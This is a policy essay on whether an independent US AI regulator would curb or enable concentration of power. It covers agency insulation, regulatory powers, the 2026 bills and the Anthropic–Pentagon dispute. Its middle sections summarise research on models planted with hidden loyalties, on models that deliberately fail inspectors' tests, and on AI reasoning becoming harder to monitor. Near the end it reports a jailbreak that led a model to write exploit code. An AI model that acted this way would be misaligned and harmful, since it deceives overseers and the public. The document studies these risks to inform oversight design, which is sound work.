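# Whether an independent AI regulator would check or enable concentration of power

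## What is an insulated AI regulator, and what would it control?

An insulated AI regulator is a public body that oversees advanced AI. A law or the body's structure prevents elected politicians from directing its decision-makers or dismissing them at will. Supporters want one to stop any company head or president from misusing the technology. Opponents reply that a body that controls who may build or use advanced AI, and doesn't answer to voters, would itself hold too much power, and that companies, a party or a small circle of experts could take it over. The United States has no such regulator as of December 2026, so the dispute is about designs, bills and the record of agencies in other fields.

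Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Both camps fear that these models will bring about a concentration of power, in which one person or small group can make decisions of great consequence that nobody else can block or reverse. The last part of that definition matters most, because presidents and company heads make consequential decisions every week, but a court, a legislature, a board of directors or a competitor can usually undo them. A regulator whose refusals no court could overturn would also meet the definition, even if its staff were public-spirited.

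In this debate, "executive" can mean a company head or a president. Company heads run the firms that train frontier models, and they decide what to build, whom to sell it to and on what terms. Presidents command the departments and armed forces that might use the models. The two can conflict. In *AI for the People*, Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman whose district includes Silicon Valley, recounts that the US Department of Defense asked to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Amodei's refusal checked the government in that case, but Khanna asks about all the other companies seeking defence contracts.

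### How a legislature insulates an agency

The usual model in the United States is the cabinet department, which Protect Democracy's *What does it mean for an agency to be independent?* describes as a body under a single secretary whom the president may dismiss at will. The secretary is a political appointee, an official whom a president or minister chooses and can remove at any time. Insulating an agency means departing from this model, which a legislature can do in several ways, together or separately.

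The best-known form of insulation is removal protection, a rule that allows dismissal only for stated causes, and not over policy. The usual American wording is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) surveyed the statutes of 81 federal agencies and found removal protection in 23. It also noted that the Supreme Court had never defined the three causes. The protection therefore worked mostly by deterring dismissals, since the president had to name a cause in public and perhaps defend it before a judge. In 2026 the Court ruled on how far Congress may still grant such protection. A reputation for independence protects members less well than a written rule. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had long been regarded as independent, although no statute protected its members from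 removal. *Testing the Independence Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that President Trump asked three of them to resign or face dismissal on the third day of his second term.

A fixed term sets how long an official should expect to serve. If the term outlasts the president who made the appointment, that president cannot influence the official by offering reappointment. Staggered terms end at different times, so no president can replace a whole board at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, has five members with staggered five-year terms, so about one seat opens each year. A new president who waits for terms to run out fills a majority of the seats only in the third year. At the Federal Reserve, which has seven governors with fourteen-year terms, the same president would fill about two seats in four years. However, Datla and Revesz warn that long terms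 raise the risk of dependence on staff and influence by interest groups. Long terms also make entrenchment possible, in which a faction uses them and removal protection to stay in control after losing elections.

Party-balance rules cap the number of members from one party, usually at a bare majority. The president's party can still win every vote, but the minority members see the same papers and can object in public. In many agencies the president also picks the chair, and *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin, 2013) notes that presidents often use chairs to advance a particular agenda.

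Funding can also insulate an agency. Selin calls the power to appropriate funds arguably the most important tool Congress has for controlling agencies. Some statutes remove that control by letting an agency collect fees or draw on another source. Congress did this for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders. It also gave the bureau's single director a five-year term and removal protection, according to the American Constitution Society's *SEILA LAW LCC v. CFPB and the Persistent Myths of Presidentialism*. The Supreme Court struck down the removal protection in 2020, and the funding alone did not protect the bureau from a hostile president. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the bureau's building to staff and moved to lay off as many as 90 percent of them, according to AIER's *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution*.

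That case also shows why an agency needs its own staff. Civil service law protects most federal employees against dismissal without cause, but some statutes exempt an agency's workers, which makes hiring more flexible but also makes the workers easier to pressure politically. Presidents can also weaken this protection. On the first day of his second term, Trump reclassified thousands of employees so that he could fire them more easily. An AI regulator also needs to hire and keep people who can test frontier models, because otherwise it must rely on the companies' own accounts of what the models can do.

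No single feature makes an agency independent. Datla and Revesz conclude that agencies lie on a spectrum. Selin, who coded 50 structural features of 321 agencies, found two separate dimensions of independence: limits on who may lead an agency, and limits on political review of its decisions. A commission could have members protected from removal, staggered terms and party balance, and still have to send every major rule to the White House budget office for review. Selin argues that the usual focus on boards, terms and removal obscures the second dimension, which considerably affects how much influence a president has in practice. A proposal for an "independent" AI agency is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who would review the agency's rules.

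### Insulated from whom?

Gillian Metzger wrote in the law journal Jotwell in 2011 that how to make an agency independent "depends on what we want the agency to be independent from". For an AI regulator, that could include the president, the legislature and the industry.

*Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, observes that when an agency is insulated from the president, Congress typically gains the control the president loses, though not always. For example, if a commission's members are protected from removal but Congress votes on its budget every year, the president has fairly little control over the commission, while the committee that writes its budget has considerable control. If the agency has its own revenue, both the president and Congress lose some control over it.

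Removal protection does little to limit the industry's influence. A commissioner whom the president cannot fire may still hope for a job at a company the agency regulates. Capture is the steering of a regulator towards the interests or beliefs of a group it should be independent of, usually the regulated industry, though it can also be a party or a school of thought. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argues that legislators often insulate agencies because they fear capture, and that the standard features of insulation are not enough to prevent it. By Metzger's account, Barkow puts more weight on guaranteed funding, requirements of expertise, limits on moving between agency and industry, and the agency's ability to gather and publish information itself. The statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, requires members to be respected experts in nuclear safety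 and bars them from having any significant financial relationship with the Department of Energy or its contractors.

Companies can capture a regulator by pressing for less regulation as well as by asking for more rules to keep out newcomers. Work from the Tobin Project, an American research organisation, calls the first kind "corrosive capture" and suggests that it is probably now much more common than the second. An AI regulator could face both, since a large developer might welcome an expensive licence that small rivals cannot afford while lobbying for easy tests.

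These aims can conflict. The campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator with staggered terms, party balance and funding from fees on the companies it regulates. The group's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* presents the fees as a way to align incentives and speed up action. The fees would reduce Congress's control over the agency but make its income depend on a handful of firms.

### The powers, from weakest to strongest

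Besides deciding who makes the regulator's decisions, which is the purpose of insulation, a legislature must decide what powers the regulator has. Proposals differ on these powers at least as much as on insulation. The powers below are listed in order of how far each lets the regulator override a company's own decision.

1. Receiving reports. Companies register and disclose accidents and risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, includes a duty on large developers to report catastrophic risks even from models that they use only internally. The holder learns things that voters and most of the government do not know, but gets no say over what companies do.

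2. Inspecting and testing. The holder no longer has to take the company's word. It still cannot stop anything. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes this point about a plan for mandatory tests before release: its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator could not block a model, and that a deadline would let developers ship if the tests ran late. The requirement would then be only as strong as the evaluator's staff and tools.

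3. Publishing findings. A bad report can cost a company customers and investors, or bring on a lawsuit. Choosing what not to publish is also a form of influence, and outsiders will rarely notice it.

4. Ordering corrections. The regulator can require a company to fix a fault, with penalties if it does not. The model stays on the market, or on its way there, but the company no longer has the last word on its design.

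5. Blocking a release. This is a veto, and it comes in two forms. Under a licence, the model stays off the market until the regulator agrees, so delay alone is enough to stop it. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, favour putting the burden on companies in this way for the riskiest systems, since industry has far more technical expertise than any regulator. Under an emergency order, the release goes ahead unless the regulator acts. The FRONTIER Act takes the second route: a provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, the government must justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks for one, and the developer can go to court.

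6. Deciding who may use a model. Blocking a release treats all customers alike, whereas this power lets its holder choose among them. Anderljung and Korinek give a mild example, in which only vetted researchers could use systems able to identify new pathogens. The same power could admit one company, ministry or ally and shut out another. Together with the power to decide who may develop or release a frontier model, it makes up what is called access control.

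7. Stopping training. Here the regulator decides whether a model will exist at all, before anyone can know quite what it would do. ControlAI proposes a licence for any training run above 10^25 computing operations, and another for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. A data centre running at exactly that speed would need more than three years to reach the training threshold, so the second licence would cover many operators who are nowhere near building a frontier model.

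The steps can be hard to separate in practice. Suppose a regulator may only test models and publish the results, but insurers and large customers refuse any model it has not cleared. Companies then cannot safely release a model without the regulator's clearance, even though no law requires it. This is called de facto licensing, and it can give a formally weak agency something close to the fifth power.

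### American proposals, and what exists instead

On 7 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. It calls for licensing by "an independent oversight body" (Office of Sen. Blumenthal). Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and would run a public database of models and incidents. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules "to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns".

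The framework covers most of the list up to the fifth power, and it addresses the risk of capture by industry. It calls the regulator "independent" but specifies no term of office, removal rule or source of funds to insulate it from the president. Congress did not enact the framework, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. A later bill from the same two senators would require tests before deployment and have the Department of Energy gather evidence, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The Department of Energy is a cabinet department, and the president can remove its secretary at will.

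Khanna's proposal is less specific. His April 2026 essay asks for mandatory third-party verification of advanced models and a "robust federal agency" like those for nuclear energy or aviation. In a 2026 interview with the Bucks County Beacon, a Pennsylvania news site, he cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as examples. These agencies are not equally insulated. The first two each have five members with staggered terms and removal protection. The aviation agency is part of the Department of Transportation and has a single administrator with a five-year term and no removal protection. That difference may not matter much for aircraft safety, but it is central for a regulator that is supposed to withstand a president, and Khanna's examples don't settle which structure it would have. His essay is mainly about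 "tech oligarchs", meaning company heads. Later in 2026, political appointees controlled access to some AI models, which made presidential power just as pressing a concern.

The bills of 2026 would mostly give strong powers to officials and agencies that are not insulated. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The furthest-reaching bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency has rules in place. Sanders and Casar call this agency "cabinet-level" in *The Ban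 Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Cappelletti reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. An advisory board of experts would give the agency independent but nonbinding advice.

None of this is law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) found no comprehensive federal AI statute as of mid-August. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described bills still in committee and lawmakers looking to the Congress that convenes in January. Existing agencies cannot fill the gap by themselves, because a June 2026 executive order forbids them to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products (Defense One, 2026).

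The United States does have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department that tests models and works with companies on a voluntary basis. In August 2026 Khanna wrote to the Secretary of Commerce about the center's lack of permanent leadership. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), he also cited reports that the center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

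## How could such a regulator stop leaders from misusing AI?

The strongest case for an insulated regulator starts from the fact that leaders today need other people to carry out their plans. A president who wants to defy a court needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to go along, and a company head with an illegal plan needs engineers. Some of them refuse, stall or talk to journalists. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader could replace them with AI systems. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI.

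The paper describes three dangers: AI workforces that obey a single leader, loyalties that someone has hidden in a model, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, which was far ahead of anything available when the paper was written in April 2025. It focuses on misuse by company heads, heads of state and military officials.

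### AI workforces that obey one leader

An obedient AI workforce could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers reply that these would hurt productivity. The finished system will follow unethical instructions if they are legal, which could include instructions to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model. In a military scenario, the head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that robot soldiers obey presidential orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority.

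A regulator could require developers to settle what a model should do when a leader's order conflicts with the law. Many developers write model specs, which describe how a model should behave and are used in training. An inspector could read the spec, ask how the model handles such orders, and then test it in many situations where they arise. Davidson and his co-authors want several independent groups to run such tests. They also want the models that companies use for AI research to refuse to help anyone evade security or plant a loyalty in a model.

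Deciding how a model should behave is harder than testing how it does behave. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the law is on their side. A test can show which of them a model obeys, but not which it should obey. If a regulator decided that, it would be making a constitutional decision.

### Loyalties hidden inside a model

A model with a hidden loyalty works normally for its owner while secretly serving somebody else. Forethought considers company heads the people most likely to create such models. A chief executive whose AI workforce already obeys every order could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would then do the same to its successors, until one of them was designing or running military systems. If the army tests models when it buys them, it could be too late, because the loyalty might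 be several generations old and the models might have put great effort into passing the tests.

In the 2025 AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that controlling 10 percent of military systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis. He relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed when soldiers believe that everybody else has already accepted them. Checking most suppliers would therefore not be enough for a regulator, because one unexamined company with a tenth of the market could supply the force for a coup.

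The main tool against hidden loyalties is an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has objectives that its developer has not disclosed. Forethought says a good audit needs access to the model's internal workings, its training data, its training code, the history of changes to that code and other logs. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse outsiders most of this, so Forethought suggests a fallback in which internal teams do the thorough audit and outsiders do a shallower one. The fallback is weak when the suspect employs the internal team. A regulator with a legal right of inspection wouldn't need the fallback, and this is probably the clearest advantage a public body has over voluntary auditing.

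A regulator could also make loyalties harder to plant by requiring that separate teams handle different stages of development and that more than one person review every code change. It could also keep a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) at the end of training. If someone later altered the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. However, this would not catch a loyalty planted during training, because it would already be in the model when the regulator took the fingerprint.

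### Exclusive access to powerful capabilities

Exclusive access would be dangerous even if governments and armies used little AI. Davidson explains on AXRP how it could help a president carry out an executive coup. In such a coup, an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela. This usually involves a long struggle with courts, legislators and opponents. A president who had a far better AI strategist than they did, and could deny them a similar one, would have an advantage throughout.

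Forethought expects fewer companies to be able to afford the largest training runs, and fewer people within each company to have access to the best models, as AI replaces some researchers and safety rules restrict the others. These rules may not bind leaders. A chief executive could demand an unmonitored model to improve productivity or reduce legal liability, and a head of state could demand one for national security.

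The obvious remedies are to require companies to disclose what their internal models can do and to share access to them. How widely they should share depends on the capability. Under one proposal, strategy and planning tools would go to the public where possible. Hacking tools would go first to the people who secure critical systems, and AI research tools would go to employees and auditors. Few people would have weapons-design tools, but several government bodies would oversee their use.

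Preventing misuse by leaders can conflict with ordinary safety regulation. A regulator that worried only about terrorists would tell a company to restrict access to a model that is good at hacking, which would leave the model with the people who run the company. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups treats access by a single actor as the worst arrangement for coup risk, and recommends that several trusted bodies share even dangerous capabilities under monitoring. So a regulator that could only block releases might protect the public from criminals but make a coup easier. To guard against both, it would have to decide who gets access, which is the power that opponents of a strong regulator fear most.

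### A company head who keeps the best model

Suppose a company finishes training a model much better than anything on sale, and its chief executive decides not to release it. The decision may look responsible, since the model is very good at hacking. The chief executive then asks for a copy without safety restrictions or monitoring, and nobody in the company can refuse. Over the next few months, the model takes over most of the company's AI research, and many of the researchers who might have objected leave. The company keeps selling its older model, so customers, rivals and the government assume it has nothing better. Meanwhile, the chief executive uses the private copy to look for weaknesses in government networks and to build a secret loyalty into a system the company is developing for the army.

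When Forethought published its report, no rule required a company to tell the public what its internal models could do. A regulator with inspection powers could intervene at several points:

1. The company has to report any training run above a certain size. The regulator therefore learns that the model exists, although the company never releases it.

2. The company has to disclose who uses the model internally, for what purpose and with how much computing power. If the products it sells account for only half of its computing, inspectors can ask about the other half.

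3. Inspectors test the model on site and record its fingerprint. They also speak to employees, whom the law protects if they report wrongdoing.

4. The logs show that one account has used an unrestricted copy for months. The regulator orders the company to monitor all such copies and to require approval from more than one person before anybody uses them.

5. The regulator orders the company to give its own researchers and outside auditors access to the model, and to let the people who defend government networks use its hacking abilities. They find and repair many of the weaknesses that the chief executive was collecting.

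6. If the company refuses, the regulator can fine it, go to court or, if the law allows, stop it from using the model.

The chief executive still runs a company with a very powerful model, but can no longer use it in secret, and other people have it too. The plan could fail if the company hid the training run, or if the model did badly on the inspectors' tests on purpose, which Forethought says a secretly loyal model could do on instruction.

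It would fail just as surely if the chief executive had helped elect the president and the president told the inspectors to leave the company alone.

### Why the president should not control the regulator

The president is one of the leaders who might misuse AI, which is a reason not to let the president direct investigations of misuse. Another argument for insulating the regulator from the president applies even to presidents who mean well. The economists Kydland and Prescott first made the general form of this argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). It concerns what the background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) calls the time consistency problem and political scientists often call the commitment problem.

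Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society is better off if nobody builds houses there, so the government announces that it will not build dams or levees to protect them. But once people have built houses, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for levees it never wanted. The government makes the best decision available each time, without being short-sighted or corrupt, but the result is still worse than if it had been unable to change its mind.

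Kydland and Prescott show the same thing with a two-period model. People make decisions x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second, and the government sets its second-period policy π₂ in between. Social welfare is S. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions respond to policy. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as fixed, and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

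A government that could bind itself in advance would take into account that people chose x₁ with π₂ in mind. The left-hand side of its condition has an extra term:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The part before the brackets measures how much the expected policy changes people's early decisions, and the part inside measures how much those decisions affect welfare. If either is zero, waiting does no harm. In the flood plain example neither is zero, because the promise of no levees would have kept people from building there.

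Approving AI models has much the same structure. A company decides how much effort to put into safety before it applies for approval, and the government decides how strict to be when the application arrives. The president promises to reject unsafe models. Then a company applies with a model that it has spent billions of dollars on, and the model narrowly fails the tests. Rejecting it would waste the money, disappoint customers and perhaps help a foreign rival, so a president who wants the best for the country may well let it through. Companies expect this and spend less on safety, so more models narrowly fail.

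Favouritism makes the problem worse. A president who has promised neutral rules can make an immediate political gain by breaking that promise when a donor's model is up for approval, or when a critic's model is due for release just before an election. Companies that foresee this have reason to spend money on winning the president's goodwill instead of on safety. This case matters most for concentration of power, but Kydland and Prescott's proof does not cover it, because they assume a government that shares society's goals.

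Their own remedy was a rule, which need not be rigid. The St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, explains in *Rules vs. Discretion* that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, provided that policymakers fix them in advance. That is difficult for frontier models. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the trouble Anthropic had with its own safety policy. He writes that with a rigid list of requirements, the ones that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Somebody therefore has to use judgement about each new model, which raises the question of who should do it.

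In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone distinguishes two reasons politicians delegate. Politicians who delegate to save time or gain expertise want an official who shares their aims and whom they can correct. But if they delegate to make a promise believable, they need an official they cannot easily overrule, because people are unlikely to rely on a promise that its maker can cancel at will. Governments have applied this second reasoning most fully to central banks. For AI, it would mean that a president who sincerely wants neutral approvals should welcome a regulator that the president cannot command.

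Delegation solves only part of the problem, however. Protection from removal spares the regulator's members the pressure of the next election, but they must still decide whether to reject a finished model when the company has invested just as much and the foreign rival is just as close. Long terms probably help more here. A commissioner who will judge the same few companies for years has a reason to refuse the first model that narrowly fails, because the other companies are watching.

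Insulation might also interrupt what the economist Luigi Zingales calls the "Medici vicious circle". *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) describes how a company can use its wealth to gain political influence and then use that influence to gain more wealth, as the Medici banking family did in fifteenth-century Florence. AI could speed up this cycle. If the president controls approvals, a developer that backs the winning candidate might get quick approvals while its rivals wait, and then use its lead to help the president, with money or with the models themselves. An insulated regulator would prevent the president from rewarding the company with approvals, but the president could still reward it with contracts, tax breaks or leniency from the Justice Department.

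### Amodei's argument that fair institutions spread power

Many people in Silicon Valley believe regulation concentrates power because large companies end up controlling the regulator. Dario Amodei replied to this view in an August 2026 post on X addressed to the investor Gavin Baker, calling the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely a false one. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power anyway because of its scaling laws, the observed pattern that models become more capable as developers use more computing power. Whoever can afford the most computing power will tend to have the best models. Amodei thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download, help only a little because the people with the most chips can make the most use of them.

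If that is right, power will be concentrated even if AI is left unregulated, so the relevant comparison is between concentrated power with a check on it and without one. This is the most important step in Amodei's argument. It seems sound, but it does not show that a regulator would be an effective check.

He compares the regulator to courts. People may find courts stuffy and elitist, but courts protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. At their best, he writes, "institutions can vest power in ideas rather than people". The analogy is useful mainly for showing what a regulator would need. Courts hear both sides, give reasons in public, allow appeals and have to decide the cases that come before them. A regulator would restrain power similarly only if the law gave it similar duties. A regulator that could reject a model without giving reasons would vest power in its commissioners.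 Courts also mostly judge what somebody has already done, while an AI regulator would often have to predict what a model might do, which leaves more room for bias.

In his June essay, Amodei wrote that he worried AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He pointed to the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases where companies captured the state or took on some of its functions. His remedy for companies includes regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with safeguards against political favouritism. The essay doesn't specify those safeguards, and the aviation agency has little insulation from the president. The reasoning of Kydland, Prescott and Majone suggests that the safeguards need detail more than any other part of the design.

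Amodei has an interest in regulation because he heads Anthropic, and costly rules could protect it from smaller rivals. He answers that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and spare the others, and cites SB 53, a California transparency law that he says exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Critics still accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Amodei's interest is a good reason to examine the details of any rule Anthropic supports, but it is not evidence against the claim that AI concentrates power without regulation.

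### Removal, military use and detection

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but still considers them worth having. A leader would find some of them difficult to remove alone, because other powerful people benefit from them and would resist. If safeguards are cheap and well designed, a leader has fewer excuses for scrapping them. And many leaders may be opportunists who would take power if it were easy but would not spend years making it easy.

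The point about opportunists is persuasive for company heads, who can't repeal a law, and for presidents who have not yet thought of staying in power. It is much weaker for a president who is already carrying out an executive coup, since such coups proceed by removing independent bodies. In that case, a regulator would mainly delay the coup and provide a warning. If the president illegally dismissed its members, the act would be public, and courts, legislators and voters could respond if they were still able to.

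Military use is a more serious gap. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that armed forces and intelligence agencies do much of their work in secret, and that their contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data on how they use the models. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to check this use themselves. In the United States, only a Department of Defense directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. Davidson says on AXRP that under current law it might be completely legal to program military robots to obey only the president. A civil regulator with access to the Pentagon might therefore find dangerous uses of AI that break no law.

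The regulator could test models before companies sell them to the armed forces. This would help against a company head who had planted a loyalty in the models, but not against a president who had the military change them after delivery. The case for a regulator is therefore stronger as a check on company heads than as a check on presidents. Most proposals for military AI rely on other institutions. Amodei suggests that courts or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. Forethought's article recommends that agencies log their use of AI and that software report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee.

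All of this depends on detection, which is getting harder. The article argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people because they "think out loud" and create records automatically. Many current models do write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check it for signs of trouble. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models before release, has found that this advantage is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and reported in December that many of them were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, says that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can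 better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

The institute did not study loyalties planted by a company head, so its results are only indirect evidence about them. A planted loyalty would probably be harder to find, because somebody with full access to the model would be trying to hide it. Forethought also warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit. This problem affects a regulator at every stage of oversight, which UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

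As models improve, disclosure and shared access are likely to lose less of their effectiveness than tests for hidden loyalties. A model may be able to defeat those tests, but an inspector doesn't have to trust the model to find out how much computing power a company uses, who has an account on its best model and whether outsiders have access to it.

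## What happened in 2026 when political appointees controlled access to AI models?

In 2026 the Trump administration cut one AI company off from government work, forced it to take its best models offline, and asked a second company to hold back a new model. The secretaries of defense and commerce and White House staff, all political appointees, were responsible for these actions. This episode is the closest there has been to a test of what happens when the officials who control access to AI models are not insulated from politics.

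### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

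On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused, accepting that the military makes military decisions but arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

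On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei is unelected, but the "veto" covered only Anthropic's own product. The Pentagon could buy another company's model, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

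Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Congress had created this power mainly for use against foreign saboteurs, and no American company had received the label before. On 26 March Lin blocked the measures while the case continued. Lin wrote in the court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude, but that these broader measures looked like punishment for criticising the government in the press.

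Lin's final ruling on 27 August went further and found unlawful retaliation. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo, which an official finished only after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but by August the government no longer disputed that Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The day after the designation, the memo's author had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

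Anthropic lost in a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, where it had to challenge a second designation made under a separate procurement law. In April the court refused to suspend that designation. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during an armed conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, holding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. The Pentagon could therefore exclude Claude from its own systems, although Lin had struck down the wider boycott.

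### Anthropic decides who may use Mythos

While the Pentagon case was in court, Anthropic was itself restricting access to one of its models. On 7 April it announced Mythos, which was so good at finding security flaws that the company considered it too risky for general release. It offered the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that about 200 firms had access by June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft.

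The risk was real, since by June Mythos had found 23,019 problems, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). But a private company, Anthropic, was deciding who could repair their systems first. No law specified whom it had to admit, and a firm it left out had no regulator to appeal to. Anthropic also decided when the caution should end, and it released a version to the public less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). So access was controlled even without a regulator, but by the head of a company.

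Parts of the government wanted Mythos too. According to news reports that Lin cites in the August ruling, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA started using it in April, while government lawyers were still defending the claim that Anthropic was a security threat.

### Executive Order 14409

Mythos also prompted Trump to sign an executive order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told officials to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom they could choose together with the government.

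The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, over concerns about innovation. According to media accounts the center cites, the investor David Sacks was instrumental in the delay, although he had stepped down as White House AI czar in March.

The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot base a licence on this order, but the disclaimer doesn't stop them from using powers they hold under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue to enforce the disclaimer.

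Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum directing agencies to ensure that no company could cut off an AI system they relied on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that within days the government made Anthropic cut off American allies in the same way.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* cites Axios reporting that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

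Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily and Amodei refused.

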